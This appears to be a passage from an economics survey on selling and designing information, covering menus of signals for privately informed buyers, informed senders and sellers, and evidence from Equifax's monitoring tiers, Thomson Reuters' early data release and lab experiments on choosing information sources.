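The sender offers a menu of two reports, one showing where a borrower stands relative to bank A's cutoffs and the other relative to bank B's. Banks A and B each get everything they need. Bank C must choose one of the two, and either choice leaves one of its cutoffs wrong by 0.05 and the other by 0.15. A single report that served both A and B perfectly would have to show where the borrower stands relative to all four of their cutoffs. Bank C could then use 0.20 from A and 0.80 from B, so neither of its cutoffs would be wrong by more than 0.05. If a bank's loss grows with the square of the error, C's loss is five times as large with the menu as with the single report.

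Kolotilin and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a menu can produce outcomes that no single signal can. With two decisions, each bank needs only one cutoff, so the sender has nothing to bundle. With three, the sender can offer cutoffs in pairs, which prevents a bank from combining the best parts of different pairs.

*Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2021) gives an example in which the sender profits from this. A seller wants to sell as many units as possible at a fixed price of 3.33. Quality ω is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the buyer has a private taste θ of 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6. The first unit is worth 4(θ + ω) to the buyer and the second 3(θ + ω). No buyer wants a third.

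In the best menu, the signal for the least keen buyer groups roughly the best 6 percent of qualities with the worst 16 percent. That buyer buys nothing from the group, so the seller loses some sales of its best products. But the grouping makes the signal unattractive to the keenest buyer, who would want two units of the best qualities and none of the worst. With that signal, the keenest buyer would know only that quality in the group averages about 0.32 and would buy one unit, which is too few if the quality is among the best and too many if it is among the worst.

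The keenest buyer's own signal reveals only whether quality is above about 0.06, and the buyer takes two units if it is. If everyone saw all the signals, the keenest buyer would sometimes learn that quality was in the mixed group, where qualities above 0.06 average about 0.43. At that average a second unit is worth only 3.1, so the buyer would take one instead of two.

Menus can also help with two decisions if there are at least three states. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers pay on time, pay late and default. A cautious lender earns 1 on a borrower who pays on time, and loses 2 on one who pays late and 4 on one who defaults. A bolder lender also earns 1 on a borrower who pays on time, but loses only 1.5 on one who pays late and 2 on one who defaults. Neither would lend without information. A regulator wants the cautious lender to lend as often as possible and the bolder one to lend less.

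The regulator can offer two free reports. One recommends everyone who pays on time and half of those who pay late. The other recommends everyone who pays on time and a quarter of those who default. The cautious lender breaks even with either, so it is willing to take the first and lend to 50 percent of applicants. The bolder lender does better with the second and lends to about 42 percent. If the regulator used a single report that got the cautious lender to lend to 50 percent, the bolder lender would lend to the same 50 percent. The example works because the difference in cost between late payment and default is much larger for the cautious lender than for the bolder one. Kolotilin and colleagues give a general version of it.

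Candogan and Strack show that if the sender's payoff is never negative and there are n types, showing everyone the best single signal gives the sender at least 1/n of the payoff from the best menu. The sender can reach this bound by taking the signal on the menu that contributes most to its payoff and showing it to everyone. Li and colleagues found the same fraction for a seller who offers only full information.

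The loss can reach this bound. In Candogan and Strack's example, all receivers have the same preferences, but the sender wants each type to do something different. With one signal, they all act alike, so at most one type does what the sender wants. The menu contains a different signal for each type. The receivers value these signals equally, so each type is willing to take the one meant for it and then does what the sender wants.

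A menu can also be easier to design. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, show that a computer can find the best menu of free signals quickly, whereas even approximating the best single signal to within a fixed fraction is computationally hard in general. Every type sees the same message from a single signal, so with ten types and three decisions the signal might need a separate message for each of the 59,049 combinations of decisions. A menu needs at most three recommendations for each type, or 30 in all.

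## What if the seller already knows the state when choosing the menu?

A credit bureau usually has a borrower's payment history on file long before a lender asks about it. The models so far assume that the bureau sets its menu without using that history. In Cai and Velegkas's version, the seller posts the menu before chance determines the state and the buyer's type. Zhong's seller also fixes its menu before seeing its signal. Babaioff and colleagues assume that the seller knows the state but faithfully follows a fixed protocol.

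An informed seller chooses the menu after learning the state. It still runs every test honestly, so lenders can trust the reports. But its choice of menu is now also a signal, which lenders see without paying.

Suppose half the lenders put the probability of repayment at 0.2 and the other half, the high types, put it at 0.7. A seller that knows the borrower will repay should expect to meet a high type, because lenders' own evidence tends to be correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability of meeting one is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2) = 7/9. If the seller knows the borrower will default, the probability is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8) = 3/11.

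| What the seller knows | Chance of a high type | Revenue from the menu at 0.16 and 0.30 | Revenue from full information at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0.230 | 0.200 |
| The borrower will repay | 7/9 | 0.269 | 0.200 |
| The borrower will default | 3/11 | 0.198 | 0.200 |

So the seller would like to offer two products when the borrower will repay and one when the borrower will default. But lenders who understood this could learn the state by counting the products before paying anything, and the seller would earn nothing in either case.

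The seller's knowledge changes its preferred menu only if high types make up between about 10 and 52 percent of lenders. In the earlier example with clean and troubled files, they made up 60 percent, so the seller would prefer the distorted menu whatever it knew, and lenders would learn nothing from seeing that menu.

### The same menu in both states

Myerson (1983) described the general dilemma in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*. People who design rules for others can conceal what they know only by choosing the same rules regardless of it, but their knowledge may affect which rules they prefer. Myerson's solution rests on the inscrutability principle.

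The seller who offers two products in one state and one in the other ends up giving every lender full information for free, because the menu reveals the state. It could get the same result by offering free full information in both states. The same is true of any choice that depends on the state. The seller can build whatever the choice would have revealed into a single mechanism and offer that mechanism in every state. Economists can therefore consider only designers who always make the same offer, without loss of generality.

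The principle doesn't determine which offer that will be. Mylovanov and Tröger, in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, show that an informed designer can still implement the contract it would have chosen before learning anything if payments are possible, each side's information matters only to itself, and the two sides' information is unrelated. A manufacturer that privately knows its own costs might meet these conditions, but the credit bureau doesn't, because its information is what the lender wants to buy and is correlated with the lender's belief.

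Even a seller that commits in advance can reveal its information if its terms depend on the state and the buyer returns repeatedly. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, Doval and Smolin (2025) describe a good that some buyers value at 0.5 and others at 1. Demand is equally likely to be low or high, and only the seller knows which. A third of buyers value the good at 1 when demand is low, and two thirds do when it is high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high.

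A buyer who values the good at 0.5 thinks demand is high with probability 1/3, so this buyer expects to pay 0.5. A buyer who values it at 1 expects to pay 1. In a single sale, the seller therefore takes the whole surplus, an average of 0.75. But a buyer who has paid 1.5 once knows the price will be 1.5 next time and stays away. Doval and Smolin prove that when the good's value to a buyer doesn't depend on the state, a seller using a fixed rule can do no better in the long run than if buyers knew the state from the start. In this example, the best the seller can then do is charge 0.5 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, for an average of 0.583.

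### Persuaders who know the facts

Most research on informed senders leaves out prices. Perez-Richet (2014), in *Interim Bayesian Persuasion*, studied a sender seeking approval from a receiver who wants to approve only good cases. The sender knows whether its case is good before it chooses a test. A sender with a bad case always wants to choose the same test as a sender with a good case, since any other choice would reveal that its case is bad.

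The prosecutor from the previous section fits this model if he already knows whether the defendant is guilty. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor can secure a conviction by ordering an investigation that reveals everything, so he won't accept a lower chance of conviction. All 30 guilty defendants out of 100 are therefore convicted in every equilibrium. The number of innocent defendants convicted can be anything from 0, as under full disclosure, to 30, as when the prosecutor committed in advance.

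If no available test can ever prove a good case, any test can be part of an equilibrium, because the receiver may treat the choice of any other test as a sign of a bad case. Perez-Richet tried three ways of ruling out implausible beliefs, and all three selected the outcomes best for a sender with a good case.

The result can be very sensitive to which tests are available. Suppose test scores follow a normal distribution, the receiver would approve without a test, and the sender can choose any precision within some range. A sender with a good case does best with either the least precise test or the most precise one. A small improvement in the most precise test could therefore move everyone to it from the least precise one.

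Perez-Richet assumes that conclusive evidence overrides whatever the receiver inferred from the choice of test. Koessler and Skreta (2022) show in *Informed Information Design* that the usual definition of equilibrium doesn't require this. A judge can conclude that a defendant is innocent as soon as the prosecutor orders an unexpected investigation, and keep believing it after the investigation proves guilt. Such beliefs can support an equilibrium in which the prosecutor never wins a conviction.

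Koessler and Skreta therefore propose a stricter standard. An outcome is interim optimal if the designer has no credible way to improve on it. A credible alternative must come with a belief for the receiver that puts weight only on states where the designer would strictly gain by switching. They prove that an interim-optimal outcome always exists in their model and that every such outcome is an equilibrium.

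In one of their examples, a sixth of defendants are guilty. The judge imposes two decades in prison if guilt has a probability of at least 1/3, and three decades if it has a probability of at least 2/3. The prosecutor wants sentences to be as long as possible. For 60 defendants, 10 of them guilty, the results are:

| When the prosecutor chooses the investigation | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Sentence | Average decades per defendant |
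|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the facts | 10 | 20 | Two decades | 1 |
| After learning the facts | 10 | 5 | Three decades | 0.75 |

The second row shows the interim-optimal outcome with the highest average payoff for the prosecutor. A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty won't accept a two-decade sentence when proof would bring three decades. The investigation therefore has to be convincing enough to bring the longer sentence, which means convicting fewer innocent people. The prosecutor's knowledge reduces his average payoff by a quarter.

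If the judge could only acquit or impose a twenty-year sentence, the prosecutor would lose nothing by knowing the state before choosing what to disclose, because he would already be getting his best possible outcome when the defendant is guilty. Koessler and Skreta prove that the commitment solution still holds whenever a single receiver has two possible actions and the designer always prefers the same one.

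With more actions, if the designer's payoff never rises and then falls as the receiver's belief moves in one direction, an outcome is interim optimal exactly when the designer does at least as well in every state as it would by revealing that state. Such outcomes can differ greatly from the commitment solution. One example is a lobbyist whose payoff rises with the policy that a politician chooses, but by less and less. As the politician's choices become finer, the lobbyist reveals almost everything if it already knows the facts, but almost nothing if it commits in advance. For some prior beliefs, the informed lobbyist would do better on average if it could only make unsupported claims, which the politician would ignore.

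### When the commitment solution breaks down

If the designer's preferred decision depends on the state, the commitment solution may not be an equilibrium. Koessler and Skreta give an example that can be restated in terms of lending. A bank gains 3 when a rival refuses a good borrower and 1 when the rival lends to a bad one. The rival thinks the borrower will repay with probability 0.75, and would lend if it learned nothing more.

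If the bank chose before learning the state, it would give the rival a test that clears two thirds of good borrowers and no bad ones. A bad report lowers the rival's belief that the borrower is good to 0.5, so the rival is willing to refuse the borrower. The bank gains 3 from each of the good borrowers who aren't cleared, an average of 0.75 per applicant.

But once the bank knows that a borrower will default, this test is useless to it, because the rival will certainly refuse. The bank would prefer a test that reveals nothing, since the rival might then lend. Let β be the probability that the rival refuses after such a test. If β is less than 1, the bank gains by switching when the borrower will default. If β is more than 1/3, the bank gains by switching when the borrower will repay, because it then expects 3β instead of 1. Every value of β meets at least one of these conditions, so the original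 test can't be an equilibrium. Revealing nothing is interim optimal, but it earns the bank an average of only 0.25.

### Senders who know only part of the story

A drug company may know from animal tests that a drug is promising without knowing whether it works in people. Hedlund (2017) modelled persuasion by such partly informed senders. The sender's experiment tests the state itself and can't also disclose the sender's private evidence. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, points out that the inscrutability principle fails here, because a single experiment can't contain the evidence that different choices would have revealed.

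A seller with private information tends to disclose more. Suppose a trial passes every drug that works and half of those that don't. Making the trial tougher, so that it passes only 40 percent of the drugs that don't work, lowers the chance of passing by 4 percentage points for a company that is 60 percent sure its drug works, and by 6 points for a company that is only 40 percent sure. Because a more confident company loses less from a tougher trial, it can choose one to show its confidence.

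In Hedlund's model, once a standard restriction rules out implausible beliefs, the choice of experiment either reveals the sender's private evidence or reveals the state completely. According to Jiang, Kosenko later found that less informative outcomes are still possible if the receiver has only a few actions or the sender can't choose every experiment.

Experiments are free in Hedlund's model, and Jiang shows that costs can reverse the result. Jiang's cost has one component for good news and another for bad news. Good news is expensive for a startup that pays its engineers a bonus for every feature that works. Bad news may cost more in a drug trial because the company has to treat the patients its drug didn't help.

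For a test that is equally accurate in both states, the cost is proportional to

C_g μ + C_b (1 − μ)

where μ is the sender's belief that the state is good, and C_g and C_b are the unit costs of good and bad news. If approval is worth 1, C_g is 0.10 and C_b is 0.02, raising the test's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent costs about 0.078 for a sender at μ = 0.8 and 0.033 for one at μ = 0.2. The confident sender expects more good news, so it pays more than twice as much for the better test.

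If good news isn't too expensive compared with bad news, Jiang finds a single plausible equilibrium, in which different senders choose different experiments. Every sender except the least confident runs a more informative experiment than it would if the receiver already knew its evidence. If good news is expensive enough, more confident senders no longer have a stronger reason to test than less confident ones. All senders may then choose the same experiment in equilibrium, and it can be less informative than the one an uninformed sender would run. An investor might therefore learn less from an entrepreneur who started with private knowledge of the technology.

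### Tests the receiver doesn't see

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender whose commitment is limited in a different way. The sender runs a public experiment and reports the result, but can then run more experiments in private and disclose only the results it likes. For example, a drug company could register its main trials in advance, then conceal unfavourable results from later ones. Only the sender knows how many extra experiments it can run.

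If the receiver also knows how many extra experiments the sender can run, they do no harm. A sender that can run three can make all three uninformative and disclose every result, which proves that it has hidden nothing. But if the receiver is unsure of the number, it can't tell whether the sender is hiding an unfavourable result or has no more results to disclose.

Whether this matters depends on what the sender could gain by proving the state after its best public experiment. The original prosecutor couldn't gain anything, because a guilty report already gets him the conviction and an innocent report leaves the judge certain the defendant is innocent. He can therefore do as well as he would with full commitment, whatever the judge thinks about his ability to investigate further.

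By contrast, a prosecutor who can win a sentence of either two or three decades has a reason to keep investigating when his public investigation leads to two, and to disclose the result only if it proves guilt. Dai and colleagues use an example with the same thresholds as Koessler and Skreta's, and prove that for some beliefs about the sender's capacity, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than with full commitment.

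A sender who can run more experiments can always imitate one who can run fewer, then run another and disclose it only if it helps. If every sender still received the commitment payoff, each step up in capacity would have to add at least a fixed amount to the sender's payoff. With many possible capacities, this is impossible because payoffs have a maximum. But if the receiver is almost sure how many experiments the sender can run, there is an equilibrium in which the sender loses almost nothing.

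The condition here is stricter than Koessler and Skreta's, which requires that in each state the designer's payoff, averaged over the possible reports, be at least what it would get by revealing that state. A sender who can investigate again after seeing the first report will compare its payoff after that report with what it could get by revealing the state.

### Informed sellers who charge a price

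In *Signaling by Bayesian Persuasion and Pricing Strategy* (Chen and Zhang, 2019), the seller knows whether its product is good or ordinary. It charges for the product but not for information about it, and lets the buyer try the product before deciding whether to buy. Both the trial and the price can signal quality.

Suppose an ordinary product's value to a buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A good product's value also lies between 0 and 1, but the likelihood of each value is proportional to that value. Either product costs 1/3 to supply. The best trial shows the buyer only whether the product is worth more than some cutoff, and the seller charges the average value above that cutoff.

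| Product | Trial's cutoff | Price | Chance of a sale | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/3 | 0.667 | 67% | 0.222 |
| Good, and the buyer knows it | 1/3 | 0.722 | 89% | 0.346 |
| Good, but only the seller knows it | 1/2 | 0.778 | 75% | 0.333 |

A seller of an ordinary product could earn 0.259 by copying the trial and price in the second row. To prevent this, the seller of a good product raises the cutoff to 1/2, where copying earns exactly 0.222. The tougher trial reduces sales of an ordinary product by a quarter, but sales of a good product by only about 16 percent.

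Chen and Zhang prove that this is the only outcome that survives a standard test of whether the buyer's beliefs are reasonable. They also find that neither the trial nor the price alone is generally enough to separate the sellers. As in Hedlund's model, private information leads to more disclosure than is efficient, which leaves the seller with good news worse off. If the price could adjust to what the buyer learned, the seller of a good product would reveal everything. The price usually can't adjust, because the buyer learns privately.

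In *Selling Information*, by Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), the buyer pays for the information itself. An agent knows whether it is competent and can prove it to a firm, but neither side can make binding promises, so the firm could look at the proof and then refuse to pay. Hörner and Skrzypacz show that the agent does better by giving some of the evidence away and selling the rest a little at a time.

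Suppose a firm gains 1 by hiring a competent agent and loses 1 by hiring an incompetent one. It thinks this agent is competent with probability 0.25, so it wouldn't hire without evidence, and complete proof is worth 0.25 to it. The firm has to pay the agent before each test. In a partial test, competent agents always pass and incompetent ones pass a third of the time. One pass raises the firm's belief to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.75.

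| How the agent sells its evidence | Competent agent receives | Incompetent agent receives, on average | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof for 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Partial test free, then complete proof for 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Partial test free, again for 0.33, then complete proof for 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The free test is worthwhile because the firm values proof most when it is undecided. Selling in stages also means incompetent agents collect fewer payments before failing. As the steps get smaller, the competent agent's total in this example approaches 0.69. Hörner and Skrzypacz find that selling gradually earns the agent only part of the information's value, but adding a third party lets the agent extract the maximum surplus.

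The last column doesn't change, because gradual sale only moves money from incompetent agents to competent ones. An agent that didn't know its competence would have no reason to prefer gradual sale. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, make this point about Hörner and Skrzypacz's model and find that uninformed sellers gain from gradual sale if their prior differs from the buyer's.

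In an example from Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, a manager is 90 percent sure that a firm's data are vulnerable, while the seller of a security test thinks the chance is 50 percent. Complete information is worth 0.10 to the manager. The seller first provides a free test that either proves the data vulnerable or lowers the manager's estimate to 50 percent. If the estimate falls, the seller charges 0.50 for a complete test. The manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance of having to pay and therefore expects to pay 0.10. The seller puts the chance at 5/9 and expects to earn 0.28. If they had started with the same belief, selling in stages would have earned the seller nothing extra. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez show that a regulator who gives some weight to the seller's belief may want to ban such free samples to protect the buyer.

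### Would an informed seller still degrade the low type's test?

None of these models describes a credit bureau that already knows the state and sells tests to lenders with private beliefs. Koessler and Skreta's main model has no prices, and the people their designer wants to influence have no private information. Chen and Zhang's buyer has no private information either. Hörner and Skrzypacz's firm pays for information, but the agent knows how much the firm values it. So we don't know in general how an informed seller would distort what it sells to different types of buyer.

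If an unexpected menu made lenders certain of the state, they would pay nothing for anything on it, so the seller would have no reason to change its menu. With lenders at 0.2 and 0.7, the distorted menu can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can full information at a price of 0.20, or even 0.10.

Koessler and Skreta's standard, applied to flat-price menus, rules out selling full information at a price of 0.20 when the two types are equally common. Suppose the seller unexpectedly charges 0.24, and lenders think this is 1.3 times as likely when the borrower will repay as when the borrower will default. The two types' beliefs that the borrower will repay then rise from 0.2 and 0.7 to about 0.245 and 0.752. Both types now value full information at more than 0.24, so they buy it, and the seller gains in both states.

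The distorted menu also passes this check. To earn more than 0.269 when the borrower will repay, the seller would need lenders to think repayment less likely than before, so that the high type would pay more. But the low type would then pay less, and no flat-price menu could also earn more than 0.198 when the borrower will default. In this case, an informed seller could still degrade the low type's test.

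But if only a fifth of lenders were high types, no flat-price menu would pass. With beliefs at 0.2 and 0.7, the seller could earn at most about 0.225 if the borrower will repay and 0.200 if they will default. Charging 0.24, with the same change in beliefs, would earn more than any such menu in both states. Koessler and Skreta's proof that an interim-optimal outcome always exists doesn't apply to this market, so predicting what the seller would do requires either a different standard or a wider choice of contracts.

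## Do sellers distort information in practice, and do buyers value it as the theory assumes?

Bergemann and Bonatti cite Equifax as a seller that degrades information. Its Undisclosed Debt Monitoring service watches borrowers between a loan's approval and its closing. When they wrote in 2018, the service came in Basic, Plus and Premium versions, which differed only in the number of warning flags a lender could receive.

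### Equifax's warning flags

Bergemann and Bonatti assume that the lender makes the loan unless it receives a flag. A cheaper version then misses some bad borrowers but never flags a good one, so a = 1 and b < 1 in the earlier notation. Its errors are one-sided, as they should be on an optimal menu, because Equifax leaves out some flags instead of adding random mistakes to its records.

The number of versions is harder to explain. The simplest model allows at most two products, and for these customers it predicts only one. They have all approved the loan already, so they would lend without further information. The same was true of the earlier pair of lenders at 0.7 and 0.9, and the seller gained nothing by offering them a partial test.

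More complicated models allow longer menus, for example when a lender that receives bad news can reduce the loan instead of cancelling it. Zhong's menu for optimistic lenders, who could make loans of any size, closely resembles the Equifax menu. But its extra versions raised revenue by less than 1 percent, which is a weak reason to maintain three versions.

Lenders may also already have different data. Suppose 10 percent of approved borrowers become bad risks by taking out a new loan, and another 5 percent by falling behind on payments. A bank that can already see missed payments would pay 0.10 for alerts about new loans, and a bank with no data would pay 0.15 for both kinds of alert. Equifax could charge those prices and still give each bank all the information it needed. When buyers have two possible decisions, Skënderaj's optimal menu has a separate signal for each type of buyer, so three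 types of lender could explain three versions.

A version with fewer flags may not be a damaged one. Equifax's product sheet *Undisclosed Debt Monitoring* (2020) describes a standard set of alerts for events such as new accounts, credit inquiries and late payments. Lenders can add others, including bankruptcies, and filter out those they don't want. They have good reason to filter, because many flags turn out to be unimportant. Equifax's *Don’t get blindsided by hidden debt* (2023) reports on about a million consumers between mortgage application and closing. Some 46 percent made other credit inquiries, but only about 11 percent opened another account, so at least three quarters of those with an inquiry opened nothing. Lenders have to review flagged files to find out which matter, and a lender with few staff might prefer fewer flags at any given price.

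### A two-second head start

The University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment measures how confident American households are about the economy, and its release often moves share prices. From 2007, Thomson Reuters had the exclusive right to distribute it. In return, according to Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, it paid the university $1 million a year and a further fee that depended on revenue. Parloff (2013), in *The challenge of cracking down on ‘insider trading lite’*, describes a release in three stages:

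| Time | Who received the figure | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 9:54:58 | High-speed traders, in machine-readable form | $5,000 a month, plus $1,025 for the connection |
| 9:55:00 | Other Thomson Reuters subscribers | Their normal subscription |
| 10:00:00 | The public | Free |

The Baron's *Thomson Reuters suspends early release of key data* (2013) reports that about a dozen clients had the earliest access. At those prices, they would have paid roughly $870,000 a year in total. The index may not account for the whole amount, because the same type of feed carried more than 1,200 other economic indicators.

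Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, examined trading in S&P 500 futures on 54 release days between January 2009 and June 2013. In the second that began at 9:54:58, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, compared with 87 a second at times without news. The price fell by about 0.10 percent in that second if the figure was well below forecasts, and rose by about 0.07 percent if it was well above them. More than four fifths of this movement happened in the first 200 milliseconds. The price did not react further after 9:55:00, so a subscriber who received the figure then was too late to profit from it in this market.

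New York's attorney general began an investigation, and in July 2013 Thomson Reuters suspended the early release and sent the figure to all subscribers at 9:55:00. Parloff explains that the practice didn't break federal insider trading law, because Thomson Reuters had paid for the data and wasn't betraying anyone's trust by selling it. The attorney general relied instead on the Martin Act, a broader state law. Bloomberg took over distribution in 2015 and planned to release the figure to everyone at 10:00. Its deal with the university ruled out paid early looks for at least five years, according to Poynter's *Bloomberg deal ends early looks at market-moving consumer survey data* (2014).

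Hu and colleagues measured the effect of the suspension by comparing the index with two surveys of American businesses that had never been released early. The table shows how far futures prices continued to move during seconds two to five of trading on the news. The figures are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) for a surprise of typical size.

| Survey | January 2009 to June 2013 | July 2013 to June 2016 |
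|---|---|---|
| Consumer sentiment | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| Service companies | 3.07 | 1.19 |
| Manufacturers | 3.11 | 1.58 |

With the early release, prices finished adjusting to the sentiment figure within a second. After the suspension, prices took longer to adjust, as they always had for the other two surveys. Trading in the first second fell by 85 percent, but it also fell by more than 75 percent for the other surveys, so we can't attribute most of the drop to the suspension from this comparison.

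Hu and colleagues conclude that the early release made the market more efficient and did ordinary investors little harm, because high-speed traders traded mostly with one another and prices had adjusted by 9:55:00. This assumes that ordinary investors knew to stay out of the market for those two seconds. Parloff doubts that many knew, since Thomson Reuters disclosed the earlier release only through a link in a drop-down menu on a product page.

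Other traders also lost whatever the fast traders gained. Wu and colleagues estimate that high-speed traders who placed aggressive orders during the two seconds made $41,637 in a sample of 118 stocks, and extrapolate this to about $2.5 million across more than 7,000 stocks. They consider their estimate conservative, partly because it leaves out futures. But more than 97 percent of the profit in the sample came from 40 large companies, so extrapolating to thousands of mostly smaller ones is risky.

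### What a delay damages

Thomson Reuters could presumably have sent the figure to ordinary subscribers two seconds earlier at little or no cost, so the delay looks like deliberate damage. It reduced quality generally rather than introducing a one-sided error, since good and bad news arrived equally late and the figure itself was accurate. Bergemann and Bonatti list delay, noise and coarser signals as methods Equifax could have used but didn't.

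Even so, delay can separate buyers very well. An economist or a newspaper loses almost nothing by waiting two seconds for a figure, but a high-speed trader loses nearly all of its value. Suppose a newspaper would pay $500 a month for the figure at either time, and a trader would pay $6,000 for the early figure and $500 for the late one. The seller can charge $500 for the late figure and $6,000 for the early one, and neither buyer keeps any surplus. This is McAfee's rule for damaged goods, and the delay works like the Saturday-night stay required for a discount air fare. Buyers in the lender model differ only in their beliefs and have no reason to hurry, so the argument against random noise doesn't apply to delay.

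Unlike the lenders, the traders also competed with each other. Since prices adjusted within 200 milliseconds, only the fastest of the dozen or so clients could profit, and each additional client would have made the early figure less valuable to the others. The delay may therefore have both discouraged high-speed traders from buying the cheaper service and kept other subscribers from using the figure while it was still valuable. Selling the exact figure to very few traders resembles one of the two solutions that García and Sangiorgi found for an asset market, so the case fits their theory at least as well as it fits the lender model.

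The theory also assumes that buyers know the options the seller offers. High-speed traders knew about both services, according to Hu and colleagues, and they were the ones who had to compare them. An ordinary subscriber who believed that nobody received the figure before 9:55:00 may have paid more for the cheaper service than it was worth.

### Which tests do people choose?

Laboratory experiments can show whether people value information correctly when they know exactly what is on offer. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) paid participants to guess whether a hidden state was green or orange. Participants knew the odds, and before guessing they chose one of two computerised sources with opposite biases.

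In one set of problems, the sources sometimes gave false reports. One source was always right when the state was green and the other when it was orange, so each was a one-sided test. The best choice was the source biased towards the state that already seemed more likely, just as the lender at 0.2 does best with a test that never clears a bad borrower. In another set, the sources never gave a false report but sometimes gave no report, and the best choice was the source biased against the more likely state.

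Many participants chose badly. Those who always picked the source biased towards what they already believed were as common as those who chose correctly in both sets. About half as many always picked the opposite source, and a smaller group looked for the source most likely to give a definite answer. Participants who chose the better source improved their guesses about seven times as much as those who chose the worse one. Participants did well in problems where one source was a garbling of the other, so confusion about the task doesn't explain the mistakes. They also tended to know which rule they were following and to think it was a good one.

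The most common mistake would do no harm on a menu of one-sided tests, as long as buyers think of the errors as false reports. But Equifax's service, for example, can be described either as a report that wrongly clears some bad borrowers or as an alarm that goes off only for some bad borrowers. It sounds biased towards good borrowers when described as a report, and towards bad ones when described as an alarm. An optimistic lender who looks for confirmation might therefore buy the report but reject the alarm, even though they are the same test. This is a guess based on the experiment, not one of its results.

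In another experiment by Montanari and Nunnari (2023), participants tended to consult the more reliable of two sources even when their prior beliefs made it the less informative one. The lender at 0.2 could face a similar choice between a test that is right 90 percent of the time for every borrower and one that clears 60 percent of good borrowers and no bad ones. Averaged equally over good and bad borrowers, the first test is 90 percent accurate and the second 80 percent, but the first is worth 0.10 to this lender and the second 0.12. Montanari and Nunnari attribute the participants' mistake partly to base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to the prior probability of each state.

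Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, found that the value people place on a signal responds too little to improvements in its accuracy, so they undervalue very good information. People also prefer too strongly signals that may give certainty. Ambuehl and Li trace both biases mainly to how people revise their beliefs.

A preference for certainty would affect how buyers value both products on the two-type menu. Full information always gives certainty, and the x = 0.8 test gives it whenever the report is good. The low type expects a good report from that test 16 percent of the time, and the high type 56 percent of the time. If both types would pay extra for certainty, the seller could raise the test's price a little, but the test would become much more attractive to the high type.

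*Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* finds that people will pay more, on average, for a signal whose good news is rare but informative than for full information. The low type's test has this form. However, people in that study could not use the information in any decision, and a bank with money at stake is less likely to act on such a preference.

### When the high type misjudges the cheap test

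At prices of 0.16 and 0.30, the high type is indifferent between the two products. Buying the cheap test saves it 0.14, and it expects to lose 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 by refusing the good borrowers whom the test fails to clear. If it underestimates that loss at all, it buys the cheap test. A slightly lower price for full information would protect the seller against small misjudgments, but the mistakes in these experiments are large.

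A high-type lender with extreme base rate neglect evaluates both products as if repayment and default were equally likely. It values full information at 0.50 and the cheap test at 0.40. Net of price, it expects to gain 0.20 from full information and 0.24 from the cheap test, so it chooses the cheap test. If every high type did this and low types made no mistakes, the seller would earn 0.16 per lender, less than the 0.20 it could earn by selling everyone full information.

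A seller that knew about the mistake would redesign the menu. Suppose half the lenders are high types, and they recognise only part of what they would lose through the cheap test's errors. They value full information correctly, and low types value everything correctly. The seller's best menu is then:

| Share of the loss that high types recognise | Good borrowers the cheap test clears | Price of the cheap test | Price of full information | Revenue per lender |
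|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.30 | 0.230 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.144 | 0.30 | 0.222 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.109 | 0.30 | 0.205 |
| 50% | No cheap test | – | 0.20 | 0.200 |

The less high types notice the loss from the test's errors, the less accurate the seller has to make the test. If they notice less than about 57 percent of that loss, distortion is no longer profitable, and everyone gets full information.

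Even though lenders make the same decision thousands of times, they may not learn to avoid the mistakes laboratory participants make. The cheap test's only error is failing to clear some good borrowers. A lender that follows the test refuses these borrowers and usually never finds out that they would have repaid. The errors of Equifax's service are easier to notice, because a lender that approves a bad borrower eventually sees the default.

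### What a price list can't reveal

A seller may charge more for a better version because that version costs more to supply. Equifax offers monitoring by TransUnion, a rival credit bureau, in addition to its own, and presumably has to pay for it. Thomson Reuters' high-speed clients needed a special data format and a separate connection. But costs are a poor explanation for holding back a figure that is ready to send, so the two-second delay is better evidence of screening than the Equifax versions.

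Even if every version cost the seller the same to produce, prices alone wouldn't reveal what buyers believe, because prices also depend on what a correct decision is worth to the buyer. Suppose a credit bureau charges 0.12 for a test that clears 60 percent of good borrowers and no bad ones, and 0.30 for full information. If a correct decision is worth 1, these prices imply that the two types of lender believe a borrower is good with probability 0.2 and 0.7. The bureau's best test for those beliefs would clear 80 percent of good borrowers, so the menu wouldn't fit the theory. If a correct decision is worth 0.75, the implied probabilities are about 0.27 and 0.60, and the menu fits exactly. An outsider therefore can't test the theory without knowing what a correct decision is worth to lenders.

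A proper test would also record what each lender would have done without the report, because in the two-type model the seller gains from distortion only if the two types would have made opposite decisions. Survey experiments can collect this. Fuster, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2018), in *Expectations with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, asked participants what they would pay for different signals about future house prices, and varied the cost of information. A similar study could ask lenders for their beliefs and planned decisions before offering them a menu. The 2013 suspension could also be used to study screening, because it removed one product from a menu almost overnight. Hu and colleagues used it to study futures prices, but changes in subscription fees and customer numbers would be better evidence.
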